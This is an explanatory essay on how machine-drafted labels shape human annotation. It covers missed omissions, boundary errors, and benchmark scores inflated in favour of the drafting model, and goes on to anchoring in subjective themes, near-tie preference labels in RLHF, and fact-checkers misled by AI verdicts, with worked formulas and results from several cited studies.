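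The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues, including slower responses and pairs of people searching together. Only one helped people find more of the rare targets. It placed short runs with common targets and feedback between longer runs without feedback. The equivalent for drafts would be occasional batches with many planted errors, after which checkers learn what they missed. The short runs also increased false alarms in the search experiments, so checkers might reject more correct drafts just after such a batch.

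## What checkers miss when a draft has many parts

A breed name is a draft with one part, so a checker who has looked at it has seen everything there is to check. Many drafts are sets, such as all the drug names in a medical report, all the dogs in a picture or all the segments of a video. A set can include a part that does not belong (a false find) or leave out one that does (an omission).

The checker can see an item the draft wrongly includes and only has to judge it. But nothing on the screen shows where an omission is, so the checker has to read the whole report or search the whole picture to find it, which is the work the draft was meant to save. An interface that only lets annotators accept or reject can't recover omissions at all, because neither answer adds a missing part. This is true whether they judge each part separately or the whole set at once, though rejecting the whole set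 may indicate that something is missing.

Suppose a report names 20 drugs, and the draft lists 16 of them plus two words that are not drugs. A checker deletes both wrong words but finds only one of the four missing names. Precision is the share of listed parts that are right, and recall is the share of true parts that the list contains.

| | Right | Wrong | Missing | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
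| Draft | 16 | 2 | 4 | 89% | 80% |
| False finds deleted | 16 | 0 | 4 | 100% | 80% |
| One omission also added | 17 | 0 | 3 | 100% | 85% |

Undercorrection and overcorrection rates count only the parts in the draft, so a checker who handles those parts correctly scores zero on both, even without looking for parts the draft left out. A project that rated its checkers by these two rates would give that checker a perfect score.

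If the draft's recall is r, the checker keeps a share k of its right parts and adds a share a of its omissions, then the recall of the finished set is

k × r + a × (1 − r).

In the example, this is 1 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.85. When a is zero, the finished set's recall can't exceed the draft's.

### Checking a program's list of drug interactions

Hochheiser, Ning and colleagues (2016), in *Using Nonexperts for Annotating Pharmacokinetic Drug-Drug Interaction Mentions in Product Labeling*, measured how people correct both kinds of error. One drug expert and three students with some training in chemistry marked drug interactions in 205 sections of official US drug labels. They worked from scratch in the first round. In the second, a program had marked the drug names, and in the third it had also drafted the interactions. The fourth round again had no drafts. The reference labels came from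 an earlier study in which two experts labeled the same sections and settled their differences by discussion.

The drafts in the third round were poor. The program found 42 of the 151 interactions in the reference, missed 109, and added 93 false ones.

| | Expert | Student 1 | Student 2 | Student 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False finds removed (of 93) | 93 | 88 | 86 | 88 |
| Omissions added (of 109) | 50 | 63 | 66 | 60 |
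| Right finds kept (of 42) | 19 | 31 | 31 | 29 |

Every checker removed at least 92% of the false finds, but none added more than 61% of the interactions the program had missed. The expert kept only 45% of the program's correct finds and added 46% of the missed interactions, while the students kept 72% and added 58%. Hochheiser and colleagues suggest that the expert may have relied on outside knowledge or read the guidelines too strictly, so some of the expert's apparent mistakes may be disagreements about the rules.

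It is hard to tell whether the drafts made people search less, because each round used different sections. The participants' average F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect set, was 0.77 in the first round, 0.56 with drafted interactions and 0.63 in the final round without drafts. The later sections were probably harder, since the program's own score also fell, from 0.58 on the first round's sections to 0.41 on the third's, and fatigue or confusion can't explain that drop.

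The participants disliked the drafted interactions. All four gave that round 2 out of 5 for ease of use, and many of their complaints were about deleting false finds. They suggested that the program show its interactions only after they had labeled a section themselves, to point out what they might have missed.

People who label from scratch miss a lot too. For *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators marked what short texts reveal about the speaker, and saw a model's answers only after giving their own. In their routine work on more than 10,000 texts, precision was above 0.9 for eight of the nine labels, but recall was often around 0.5. The model caught some omissions, such as a missing "vegetarian" label on the Italian for "This doesn't look vegetarian!" An expert then reviewed a subset focused on disagreements, so omissions that nobody noticed may still be uncounted.

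When a checked set has omissions, the draft may not have caused them. In the video comparison in *SAM 3*, annotators found more objects with drafts than when labeling from scratch. *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting* reports that annotators covered about as much of the text with drafts as without. Both conditions used the same 311 sentences, but no annotator labeled the same sentence twice.

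### Three ways to mark patients' personal details

Omissions are especially harmful when removing personal details from medical records, because an omission can reveal a patient's name, while a false find hides a harmless word. In *The OpenDeID corpus for patient de-identification*, Jonnagaddala, Chen and colleagues (2021) compared three ways of marking names, dates, places and identification numbers in 2,100 Australian pathology reports. They randomly divided the reports into three sets of 700, and the same two annotators worked on all three.

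For the first set, one annotator labeled from scratch and the other reviewed the result. For the second, both independently labeled every report from scratch. For the third, a program drafted the labels from lists and rules, and each annotator corrected its draft separately. For all three sets, the annotators then discussed their differences and agreed on final labels.

| Workflow | Hours working separately | Hours working together | Total hours |
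|---|---|---|---|
| One labels, the other reviews | 29.2 | 8.3 | 37.4 |
| Both label from scratch | 45.5 | 9.8 | 55.2 |
| Both correct a program's draft | 18.0 | 9.8 | 27.8 |

Using drafts took half as long as having both annotators label from scratch, not counting the time the researchers spent adding Australian names and places to the program.

The effect on quality is less clear. The paper recommends the workflow in which one person reviews the other's labels, and describes the drafts as less reliable. It reports agreement between the annotators of 0.96 for the review workflow and 0.93 when both worked from scratch. The figures for drafts, 0.87 and 0.90, instead compare the program with each annotator, so they measure how much the annotators changed. The annotators kept most of the program's marks, and about one in six of the marks in their corrected versions was new.

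Jonnagaddala and colleagues also compared each annotator's version with the final labels. Average agreement was 0.978 with review, 0.966 from scratch and 0.971 with drafts. These scores don't reflect shared omissions, because the final labels came from the annotators' versions. In the draft workflow, the final labels are corrected drafts, so a name that the program and both annotators missed does not count as an error. In the review workflow, the reviewer's version matched the final labels almost perfectly (0.9999), so those labels were practically the reviewer's own work.

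The number of final marks gives a rough check that does not depend on these scores. The researchers assigned the reports at random, so all three sets should contain personal details at about the same rate. Per 1,000 words and symbols, the final labels include 25.1 marks with review, 24.8 from scratch and 24.5 with drafts. If the drafts had caused many more omissions, the figure for drafts would probably be much lower. A difference of 1% or 2% could be due to chance, but in 700 reports it could also mean a few hundred unmarked details.

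### An assistant that repeated old labels

Drafts can also spread mistakes that people made earlier in the same project. *SemClinBr* (Oliveira, Peters and colleagues, 2022) describes a collection of 1,000 Brazilian clinical notes with about 65,000 labeled terms. Annotators chose from around 100 types, including similar ones such as "Finding" and "Sign or Symptom". The software suggested labels based on a large medical vocabulary and on how people had labeled the same terms before.

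If one annotator gives a phrase the wrong type, this kind of assistant can suggest that type when the phrase comes up again, and each accepted suggestion becomes another example that supports it. Outdated labels persist in the same way when the rules change. The project revised its guidelines as it went along, but the assistant kept suggesting labels from before the revisions.

Oliveira and colleagues concluded from their error analysis that the assistant had helped spread inconsistencies through the collection. Annotators had come to trust it so much that they accepted its suggestions quickly and carelessly. The paper doesn't compare these labels with unassisted ones, so we can't tell from it how many errors the assistant added. The researchers also looked for errors only in notes on which the two annotators had agreed poorly. When both annotators accepted the same bad suggestion, they agreed,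 so this search would tend to miss the errors the assistant was most likely to cause.

The last step could not repair omissions either. Two people labeled every note, and a third settled their differences. The third person could delete a label that both annotators had given but could not add one, because the researchers did not want the final version to rest on one person's opinion. The rule is reasonable, but it left any term that both annotators overlooked unlabeled.

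### When the label is right but the boundary is wrong

A part can also be partly right. A label in a text usually has a type and a boundary, meaning the exact words it covers. If a draft marks "the treatment" as a disease, an annotator may make only a partial correction, changing the type to "procedure" but leaving "the" inside the boundary. The boundary error is smaller and less obvious, and fixing it takes a separate edit.

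Whether a partial correction counts as an error depends on the scoring. Suppose three of the 17 drug names in the earlier example have a boundary one word off. If a label counts as right whenever it overlaps the true one, precision is still 100% and recall 85%. If the boundary has to match exactly, only 14 labels are right. Precision falls to 82% and recall to 70%, because each of the three now counts as both a false find and an omission.

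In SemClinBr, average agreement between annotators was 0.71 when both the type and the exact words had to match, and 0.83 when overlapping words counted as partial matches. Most of the disagreements the researchers examined were about which words to include, such as "the treatment" versus "treatment". People who label from scratch also disagree about this, so these figures do not show that the suggestions caused the disagreements.

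*PGxCorpus, a manually annotated corpus for pharmacogenomics* (Legrand, Gogdemir and colleagues, 2020) reports how much annotators changed a program's draft labels in 945 sentences about genes and drug response. About 94% of the draft labels overlapped a final label, but only 67% matched one in both type and boundary, so the annotators changed the type or boundary of more than a quarter of the draft labels. They also added the 36% of final labels that had no counterpart in the draft.

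These checkers clearly edited the drafts. But because the final labels began as drafts, scoring a draft against them misses any wrong boundary that nobody fixed and any missing term that nobody added. The draft's true recall may be lower than the reported 64%.

Annotators who corrected the same draft still disagreed on boundaries. Two annotators corrected each sentence separately before a senior annotator compared their versions. For phenotypes, a broad category that includes traits such as a patient's response to a drug, their agreement was only 0.31 on exact boundaries and 0.54 on overlapping ones. Legrand and colleagues then made the guidelines more specific. Annotators were to mark only "pain" in "acute pain", but all of "acute myeloid leukemia", because "acute" is part of the disease's name.

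### Drafts that include too much on purpose

If people delete false finds more reliably than they notice omissions, it may help to give them drafts that include too much. Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, tried this with people who mark errors in translated text. The researchers used a program that favors recall, so that annotators would spend less time scanning for errors. The time per marked error fell from 71 seconds to 31, quality stayed at the same level, and the researchers found little sign that annotators deferred too much to the program. (Time per error can also fall simply because people mark more errors.)

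The dictionary described in *MedLexSp* produced this kind of draft for 1,200 Spanish health texts. It marked 56,343 terms, and 46,699 remained after people revised them. Some of the deleted marks were duplicates, such as "pain" inside "headache", which in Spanish is literally "pain of head". Here too the finished labels came from drafts, and the drop in the total does not show how many terms the dictionary and the annotators both missed.

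How many extra false finds are worth accepting depends on the checkers. Putting a right part in the draft raises its chance of reaching the final set from a to k. Each added false find survives with probability u, which is the checker's undercorrection. If an omission and a false find are equally harmful, a longer draft reduces the total number of errors only if the number of false finds added per right part added is below

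(k − a) / u.

For the three students who checked drug interactions, the limit is (0.722 − 0.578) / 0.061, or about 2.4. This may be too high, because the interactions the program found were probably easier to recognize than those it missed. It also ignores the time and annoyance of deleting false finds. The expert was no more likely to include an interaction when the program had found it, so a longer draft would only have given the expert more to delete. The limit would be much higher for patients' names, because omitting one does far more harm than a false find.

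### Asking separately what is wrong and what is missing

In some tasks, the labeling rules can reveal an omission. FrameNet records which situations words evoke and lists the participants each situation requires. For a sentence about someone moving under their own power, annotators must label who is moving and, in most cases, at least one detail of where. If they label only "Mark" in "Mark was running to school", the annotation is incomplete. *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting* uses such requirements to measure how complete annotations are, and a program could use them to alert checkers to omissions.

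Someone has to look at a photograph to tell whether a draft has missed a dog, because no rule specifies how many dogs the photograph should contain. Meta's *SAM 3* pipeline therefore has two checks, the first to judge each drafted outline and the second to find anything missing. Each human checker did only one of the two. The order matters because rejecting a badly drawn outline of a real dog leaves that dog without an outline, and the second check can catch this omission along with those in the original draft.

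Meta later gave both checks to models but left the corrections to people. In the first phase, people had done all the checking for 4.3 million pairs of a picture and a phrase. The researchers used these answers to train two versions of the language model Llama 3.2, one for each check. They also reused the corrections, taking outlines people had added by hand as examples of good outlines and pictures people had finished as examples of complete sets.

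To compare the models with people, the researchers set aside one person's answer for each test case and treated the majority answer among the others as correct. The model was right about whether an outline was good 77.7% of the time, compared with 75.0% for people. It was right about whether anything was missing 81.1% of the time, compared with 81.8% for people. The people who supplied the reference answers had looked at the same drafted outlines, so an object that most of them overlooked would count as absent.

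On new kinds of pictures, the model that judged outlines usually matched people without further training, while the model that looked for missing objects usually did worse than people until it had learned from a few thousand new examples. This fits the difference between the tasks, since a checker can often see that an outline is ragged without knowing much about the object, but can't find every example of an unfamiliar dish without knowing what it looks like.

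The question about missing objects is useful even when there is no draft. If the model is given a picture with no outlines and its output is that nothing is missing, the object is presumably not there. The researchers used this output in place of SAM 3's own estimate of whether an object was present, and the system's main accuracy score rose from 54.0 to 61.2, compared with 72.8 for people. Using the other model to remove bad outlines added only 1.1 points.

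The researchers also tested uncorrected drafts by training SAM 3 on food and drink pictures that only models had checked, then comparing the results with training on pictures that people had checked and corrected. With food and drink pictures alone, the model-checked data gave clearly worse results, which the researchers attribute mainly to objects missing from the drafts that no one had added. When they mixed in an equal amount of high-quality data on other subjects, the results with model-checked pictures were slightly worse at first but eventually caught up.

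## How approved labels shift a dataset and flatter the model that drafted it

Developers use checked labels both to train models and to score them in tests. If one of the models being tested drafted the labels, it has an advantage. Whenever a checker accepts a wrong draft, that model gets credit for a right answer, and any model that answers correctly loses a point.

### A better model can get a lower score

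In the earlier invented example, a model drafted 900 of 1,000 labels correctly. The checkers accepted 891 of the correct drafts and 60 of the wrong ones, so the finished set matches the model on 951 items. Scoring the model against this set gives 95.1%, although its true accuracy is 90%.

If a is the model's true accuracy, o the checkers' overcorrection and u their undercorrection, the measured score is

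a × (1 − o) + (1 − a) × u.

The first term counts right drafts that the checkers kept, and the second counts wrong drafts that they accepted. A weaker model has more wrong drafts, so its score is inflated more. With the same checkers, a model that is 80% accurate scores 91.2%. If two projects each score their own drafting model this way, a ten-point difference in accuracy shrinks to about four points.

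Suppose a second model labels the same items with 92% accuracy. Its mistakes are unrelated to those in the finished set, and when both are wrong about an item, their labels differ. The finished set has the correct label for 931 items, and the second model matches it on 92% of those, or about 857. Measured against the finished set, the second model scores 85.7%, more than nine points below the drafting model, which is less accurate.

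The table adds two more models and a second set of reference labels, made from scratch. These unassisted labels are right 92% of the time, as in the earlier example, and their mistakes are unrelated to any model's.

| Model | True accuracy | Score against unassisted labels | Score against approved labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting model | 90% | 82.8% | 95.1% |
| Rival with unrelated mistakes | 92% | 84.6% | 85.7% |
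| Improved drafting model | 92% | 84.6% | 94.7% |
| Perfect model | 100% | 92.0% | 93.1% |

Scoring against the unassisted labels understates every model's accuracy, because the labelers also made mistakes, but it ranks the models correctly. The approved labels are slightly more accurate, at 93.1%, but scoring against them ranks the drafting model above a perfect one.

The improved model in the third row is a new version of the drafting model that keeps all its right answers and repairs 20 of its 100 mistakes, yet its score falls. Before a repair, the model's answer matched the approved label with probability u. Afterward, it matches with probability 1 − u, assuming that checkers fix every error they catch and that the model's repairs are unrelated to which errors the checkers caught. If checkers accept more than half of the wrong drafts, each repair lowers the expected score, so a developer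 who trusted this test would reject the better version.

The rival scores higher if it tends to make the same mistakes as the drafting model. If the drafting model had given the same wrong labels for half of the rival's 80 errors, the rival would score about 89.9% instead of 85.7%. Approved labels therefore favor models that resemble the one that drafted them.

### Two parsers, each ahead on its own reference labels

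Berzak and colleagues measured both effects with the grammar annotations described earlier. They had one set of reference labels made from scratch and two that began as the output of the parsers Turbo and RBG. The table shows how often each parser linked a word to the correct word and named the correct relation between them.

| How people made the reference labels | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
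| Labeled from scratch, then reviewed | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Reviewed Turbo's output | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| Reviewed RBG's output | 84.4% | 87.9% |

Turbo and RBG are practically tied on the labels made from scratch. Turbo leads by more than four points on labels that began as its own output, and RBG leads by more than three on labels that began as its own. Anyone using either of those last two sets to choose a parser would therefore have picked the one that drafted the labels.

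Each parser also scored higher on labels drafted by its competitor than on labels made from scratch, by an average of 2.5 points. The parsers evidently shared some errors, or some right answers that the people working from scratch had missed.

These scores also allow a rough estimate of how many errors the reviewers accepted. If the labels made from scratch were right, Turbo's error rate fell from 17.7% to 10.8% only because reviewers had approved its mistakes. In that case, they accepted at least 39% of Turbo's errors and at least 32% of RBG's. The true figures would be higher if reviewers also changed some correct draft labels, since those changes lower a parser's score.

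But the labels made from scratch were not always right, as the fifth annotator's blind rankings show. When a reviewer had approved a label that only one parser proposed, and the label made from scratch differed, the fifth annotator preferred the one made from scratch in 74% to 85% of cases. When both parsers had proposed the approved label, that range was 52% to 58%. Each parser's advantage on its own labels therefore came largely from worse labels. The smaller gain that both parsers shared is harder to call an error, because the approved labels behind it were almost as good as the ones made from scratch.

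Many standard collections of parsed text began as program output, including the Penn Treebank and, according to Berzak and colleagues, later collections in German, French and Arabic. On the Penn Treebank, a leading part-of-speech tagger matched the official tags 97.2% of the time. When Berzak's team had people tag 300 sentences from the same collection from scratch, in two separate versions, the versions agreed on only 95.7% of tags, even after review. The tagger's higher agreement may come partly from the official tags having begun as program output. The tagger may also have learned patterns particular to the collection, since developers train taggers on other parts of it.

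A more accurate parser's score can be inflated less this way, because the score can rise by no more than the parser's true error rate. For their Czech experiment, Mikulová and colleagues used a parser that got about 91% of words right on similar text, so checkers could have raised its score by nine points at most, compared with nearly 18 for Turbo.

### Suggested themes for community conversations

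Annotators can settle most grammar labels by following guidelines, but whether a speaker sounds mistrustful or hopeful is often open to interpretation. Schroeder and colleagues had annotators read quotations from recorded conversations and choose every theme that applied. The main set had 20 themes and 200 quotations from New Yorkers talking about health and vaccine decisions during the pandemic. A second set had 200 quotations from conversations in Boston and 41 themes, including housing costs and street violence.

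Each of the 410 crowdworkers took part in only one version of the task, usually labeling 20 quotations. Five people labeled each quotation in each version. For the New York set, one group saw no suggestions. Another saw the words "Suggested tags:" and a list of the themes GPT-4 had chosen. A third saw the same list with a note that it came from AI, and a fourth saw GPT-4's themes highlighted among the answer options.

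Everyone saw all the themes and could choose any of them, including ones GPT-4 had missed, so none of these was a strict accept-or-reject screen. Those who saw a list had to tick each suggested theme themselves to accept it, so following a suggestion took more work than ignoring it. Saving effort therefore can't explain why people followed the lists.

A theme became part of the final labels if at least three of the five annotators chose it. For each quotation, Schroeder and colleagues calculated the share of GPT-4's themes that were also in the final labels, then repeated the calculation with stricter voting rules.

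| Votes required | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 40% | 81% to 87% |
| 4 of 5 | 24% | 56% to 65% |
| 5 of 5 | 8% | 28% to 38% |

The ranges cover the three ways of showing suggestions, and the 38% came from highlighting. Meta's Llama 3.1 also supplied a list of suggestions in one version of the task, and 65% of its themes won a majority.

When a suggestion pushes all annotators in the same direction, majority voting can turn a moderate influence on each of them into a large shift in the dataset. Suppose each of five annotators has a 45% chance of choosing a theme when working from scratch and a 70% chance after seeing it suggested. If they decide separately, the chance that at least three choose it rises from 41% to 84%.

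The changed labels also made the models look much better. Schroeder and colleagues found that GPT-4's F1 score, averaged across the 20 themes, was 0.47 against the labels people made without suggestions and 0.79 against the labels they made after reading GPT-4's list. GPT-4's answers were the same both times. Llama's average rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when its own suggestions had influenced the reference labels.

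The increase varied widely between themes. For trust in community organizations, GPT-4's score rose from 0.28 to 0.82. For hopes about life after the pandemic, the score was 0.81 with either set of labels. GPT-4 and the unaided crowd already agreed well on that theme, so its suggestions had less room to change the labels.

GPT-4's suggestions could also change what a researcher concludes about the speakers from counting the themes. Without suggestions, the final labels included four quotations in which people said they had based health decisions on data, and the wish to get back to normal was four times as common. With suggestions, each theme had 19 quotations.

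The suggestions did not save time. Annotators spent an average of 54 seconds on each New York quotation without suggestions, 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's and 91 seconds with Llama's, although those who saw suggestions also had to rate how helpful they were. Annotators with suggestions reported understanding the task and the community better, but their results on test questions with clear answers did not change significantly.

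Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that crowdworkers may follow suggestions more readily than specialists do. But the policy experts in Choi and colleagues' experiment also moved toward the topics GPT-4 suggested.

### Did the suggestions make the labels worse?

The experiment with community conversations shows that suggestions changed the labels but can't show which labels were better. The crowd that worked from scratch was a noisy standard, since agreement between annotators in a preliminary test was low to medium, depending on the theme. A person looking through 20 themes can easily overlook one that fits, and a suggestion may help them notice it. The crowd working from scratch may have missed some of the 15 additional quotations about relying on data.

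GPT-4's real performance could therefore lie between 0.47 and 0.79. In the invented example, the drafting model likewise scores lower than its true accuracy when compared with the unassisted labels, and higher when compared with the approved ones.

GPT-4 and Llama matched each other more closely, with an F1 of 0.62, than either matched the unaided crowd, but this doesn't show that the models were more accurate. They could have agreed because both applied the themes more carefully than the annotators did, or because both misread the themes in the same way. Shared errors also made the parsers agree more with each other.

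On "Health Education & Support", a theme for the help people received from community health educators, GPT-4 scored 0.20 against the unaided crowd and 0.76 against annotators who saw its suggestions. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have understood the theme differently from the unaided annotators. If so, the new labels would largely reflect GPT-4's understanding under the old name, and a reader of the dataset would have no way to tell.

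The community workers who wrote the New York themes also used them to label quotations from the conversations, and those labels could help decide as an outside standard. They would not settle every disputed case, but the workers knew what the themes were for, so comparing both crowds' labels with theirs would be more informative than comparing each crowd's labels with GPT-4's.

Even if the suggestions did improve the labels, the labels would still be a poor test of GPT-4. In the invented example, the approved labels are more accurate than the unassisted ones but still produce the wrong ranking of the models.

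### Less noise or lost disagreement

Suggestions also made people agree with each other more often, which can be an improvement. If two people watching a video mark the start of a street fight at 10 and 12 seconds, they probably don't hold different views about fights, and little is lost if a draft leads both to mark 11. But if one person calls the scene abnormal and another considers it ordinary for that street, the dataset may exist to record such differences, in which case a draft that leads both to the same answer removes information.

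In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo (2025) had eighteen people divide videos into events and label each event, for example as "normal" or "abnormal". The participants completed 180 sessions, some from scratch and some with drafts from a system built on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The researchers balanced the order of the two methods. Drafts reduced the average time from 190 to 146 seconds, and 72% of the annotators were faster with them.

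People who saw drafts agreed with each other slightly more, scoring 0.67 compared with 0.62 without drafts, on a chance-corrected scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The variety of event labels changed only slightly overall. This suggests that the drafts mainly made people more consistent about where events begin and end, which probably reduced noise.

The researchers also compared each session with the consensus of all six people who labeled the same video. Sessions with and without drafts matched it about equally well, at 0.64 and 0.63. But the consensus includes the sessions being compared with it, so similar scores can hide an effect of the drafts. Suppose three people working from scratch say an event starts at 10 seconds, and three who see a draft say 12. The average is 11, so both groups are one second away from it, even though the draft may have shifted the second group's labels by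 two seconds. The actual consensus was based on groups of matching labels instead of averages, but drafts can influence it in the same way. Gutiérrez and colleagues therefore treat this comparison as descriptive and leave open the possibility that drafts influenced the labels in subtler ways.

Gutiérrez and colleagues also used CLIP to measure how similar the frames within each event were. In 25 of 30 videos, the frames were more similar when people had used drafts. This measure is open to the same objection, because CLIP had also helped to draft the events and would tend to give higher scores to boundaries close to its own. They acknowledge this bias and use the measure only to show that the results became more uniform.

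Drafts had a larger effect on labels that depend more on opinion. In *ChatGPT, why can't anyone afford a house?*, Francis, Leuzinger and colleagues (2026) had people label social media comments about the housing market. The annotators judged how concerned each writer was, which factors the writer thought affected prices, and what the writer believed was making the situation better or worse. They labeled from scratch in the first round and corrected a language model's drafts in the second.

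Agreement was much higher in the second round. The annotators also used the labels in significantly different proportions and tended to combine them differently. The model's own labels showed no similar shifts, so a difference in the comments between rounds is a less likely explanation. Francis and colleagues conclude that drafts erode the subjective side of annotation. But the drafts always came second, so part of the increase in agreement may be due to practice in the first round, which could have led the annotators toward a common reading of the labels even without a model.

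Drafts do not always make labels more uniform. *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting* reports that annotators working on FrameNet used an average of 81 different situation types per document with drafts and 68 without. The drafts contained only 53. Annotators hardly deferred to the drafts, accepting fewer than 7% of the drafted annotations unchanged.

Much of that increase probably came from annotating more of the text. Annotators produced 24% more annotations per document with drafts, while the average number of situation types per sentence was nearly the same (3.7 with drafts and 3.8 without). The comparison also measures the variety of labels, which provides little evidence about disagreement because a group could use many labels and still agree on every sentence.

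### How to tell the two apart

One test starts with how often people agree with themselves. Suppose annotators answer a yes-or-no question from scratch and answer it again some weeks later. Each person has a settled answer but sometimes slips, equally often for every person and item, and the slips are unrelated. Let s be how often people repeat their own answer and b how often two people agree. The share of items on which two people's settled answers match is then

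g = (b − (1 − s)) / (2s − 1).

If people repeat their own answers 82% of the time and agree with each other 69% of the time, g is about 80%. A draft that prevented every slip without changing anyone's mind would raise agreement from 69% to 80%. If people with drafts agree 95% of the time, the other 15 points must come from people who gave up their settled answers or made the same mistake. The housing study could have estimated this limit by having annotators label some of the first comments again from scratch.

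Review can also raise agreement between people who did not share a draft. When Berzak and colleagues had two people separately analyze the 300 Penn Treebank sentences from scratch, the two agreed on both the link and the relation for 88.3% of words. A different person then reviewed each version, and agreement rose to 90.3%. The versions had no common starting point, so the increase most likely reflects corrected slips. Researchers could test machine drafts in a similar way by giving annotators drafts from different models. If agreement rises only between people who saw the same draft, the draft is probably causing the increase.

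When a question has a right answer, a blind expert can judge whether people moved toward it. If annotators disagree about a terrier's breed, at least one of them is wrong, so the disagreement is worth removing. For a question of opinion, researchers can check whether the disagreement follows differences between the annotators. Suppose political orientation predicts how people label vaccine skepticism when they work from scratch but not when they see drafts. The drafts would then have removed a real difference between groups, since random slips would not follow political orientation. After the task, Schroeder and colleagues asked their annotators about race, gender and political orientation, the kind of information this test needs.

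All of these tests need some answers that no draft has influenced. A project can get them by hiding the draft on a random sample of items, or by asking for a person's own answer before showing the draft. *WhoSaidIt* used the second method, partly because Schroeder and colleagues and Choi and colleagues had found anchoring. If a project stores both the first answer and any later change, researchers can see whether a person corrected an oversight or gave up a different reading.

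## Checking machine verdicts on preferences and answer quality

Developers also pay people to judge what AI systems write. An annotator may choose the better of two answers to the same question, grade a single answer on a scale, or decide whether a claim is true. Language models can do this work too. A model's judgment is a draft label if the annotator sees it before deciding. The draft may be a suggested winner, a score, or a verdict such as "accurate".

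In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict annotators' choices between answers. They then train a chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly, so anything that influences the annotators can also influence the chatbot.

### Near-ties

The borderline cases here are near-ties, pairs in which both answers are about equally good. They can be common. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes a test in which annotators compared 96 pairs of conversations and marked 39 as equally good. If the form doesn't allow ties, annotators have to pick a winner anyway.

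Only people's judgment can settle which of two good answers is better. When the answers are nearly tied, no reference label can show that an annotator was wrong to accept the suggested winner, so undercorrection has no clear meaning, as it does for a dog's breed, where an expert can later discover that the label was wrong. A project can still measure acceptance inflation if some annotators judge the same pairs without the suggestion.

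Suppose a model suggests a winner for each of 1,000 pairs, and 300 of them are near-ties. Annotators who don't see the suggestions agree with the model on 90% of the clear pairs and 50% of the near-ties, or 78% overall. If showing the suggestions raises agreement on near-ties to 70% and changes nothing else, overall agreement rises to 84%. The entire 6-point gain comes from pairs where the annotators had no reason of their own to side with the model, though it could be mistaken for a small improvement in quality.

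Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the chance that people choose answer A over answer B depends on the difference between their scores, r_A and r_B:

P(A chosen) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

Solving for the difference gives

r_A − r_B = ln(P / (1 − P)).

An even split implies no difference in score, a 70% preference implies a difference of 0.85, and a 90% preference implies 2.2. Suppose the suggesting model picks the longer answer in every near-tie. When two answers are equal in quality, the reward model then learns to score the longer one 0.85 higher, instead of scoring them the same as it would without suggestions. That difference is almost two-fifths of the gap between a clearly better answer and a clearly worse one.

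The reward model also applies this preference for longer answers more consistently than the annotators did. The annotators followed the suggestions on 70% of near-ties, but the reward model scores the longer answer higher every time. A chatbot trained on those scores would learn to write longer answers. This happens only if the reward model can detect the pattern behind the suggestions in the text. If the suggestions for near-ties were effectively random, it would have nothing to learn from them.

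Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how much the labels of close pairs matter by reversing 30% of the labels in a public preference dataset. A small reward model's preferences flipped in 23% of cases when the reversed pairs had the largest score differences, and in 40% when they had the smallest, nearly as many as after random reversal of half the dataset (44%). Reversing every close pair is much harsher than nudging a fifth of them, but the result suggests that these labels strongly influence what a reward model learns. Standard tests may not reveal the damage, since randomly reversing 10% of the labels lowered the reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 points.

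### Fact-checkers who see evidence or a verdict

Factual claims have right answers, so experiments on fact-checking can show when a machine's verdict misleads people. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes a series of such experiments at Google DeepMind. Crowdworkers judged whether single sentences from the answers of Google's chatbot Gemini were accurate. Three trained fact-checkers per sentence provided the reference labels.

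The AI assistant, a specially trained version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained what they implied and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and kept the most common verdict. The assistant's confidence was the share of the remaining runs that gave this verdict.

Across 1,918 sentences, the AI was right 87.7% of the time, and individual crowdworkers without help were right 75.1% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, and people working alone did better. The researchers tested nine kinds of help on these hard sentences, each with a separate group of about 72 people, and a tenth group had no help.

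| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45% follows from the other figures in its row and the AI's accuracy.)

People who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did best when the AI was right and worst when it was wrong. By the earlier rule for when to show drafts, this display helps only if fewer than about 47% of the verdicts are wrong. About 40% were wrong, and the small overall gain was not statistically significant. Quotations without a verdict helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. A quotation can be accurate and useful even if the AI drew the wrong conclusion from it.

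A verdict shown alone did not significantly reduce accuracy on sentences the AI got wrong, but a verdict with a confidence score did. Supporting information may make a wrong verdict more convincing, although the difference between these two displays could be due to chance. Another group saw two complete outputs that argued for opposite verdicts. This neither misled nor helped them, perhaps because there was so much text that they ignored it.

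Everyone who had help also read warnings that it could be wrong. In a further test, people still followed wrong verdicts even though they could double their hourly pay by being accurate. Help improved accuracy in this task, but every kind of help made the work slower, whereas most labeling projects want drafts to save time.

The benefit disappeared as people gained experience. In a later round, crowdworkers from the same pool judged 74.1% of the hard sentences correctly without help. Showing them quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing them everything, including the verdict and confidence score, lowered accuracy to 70.0%.

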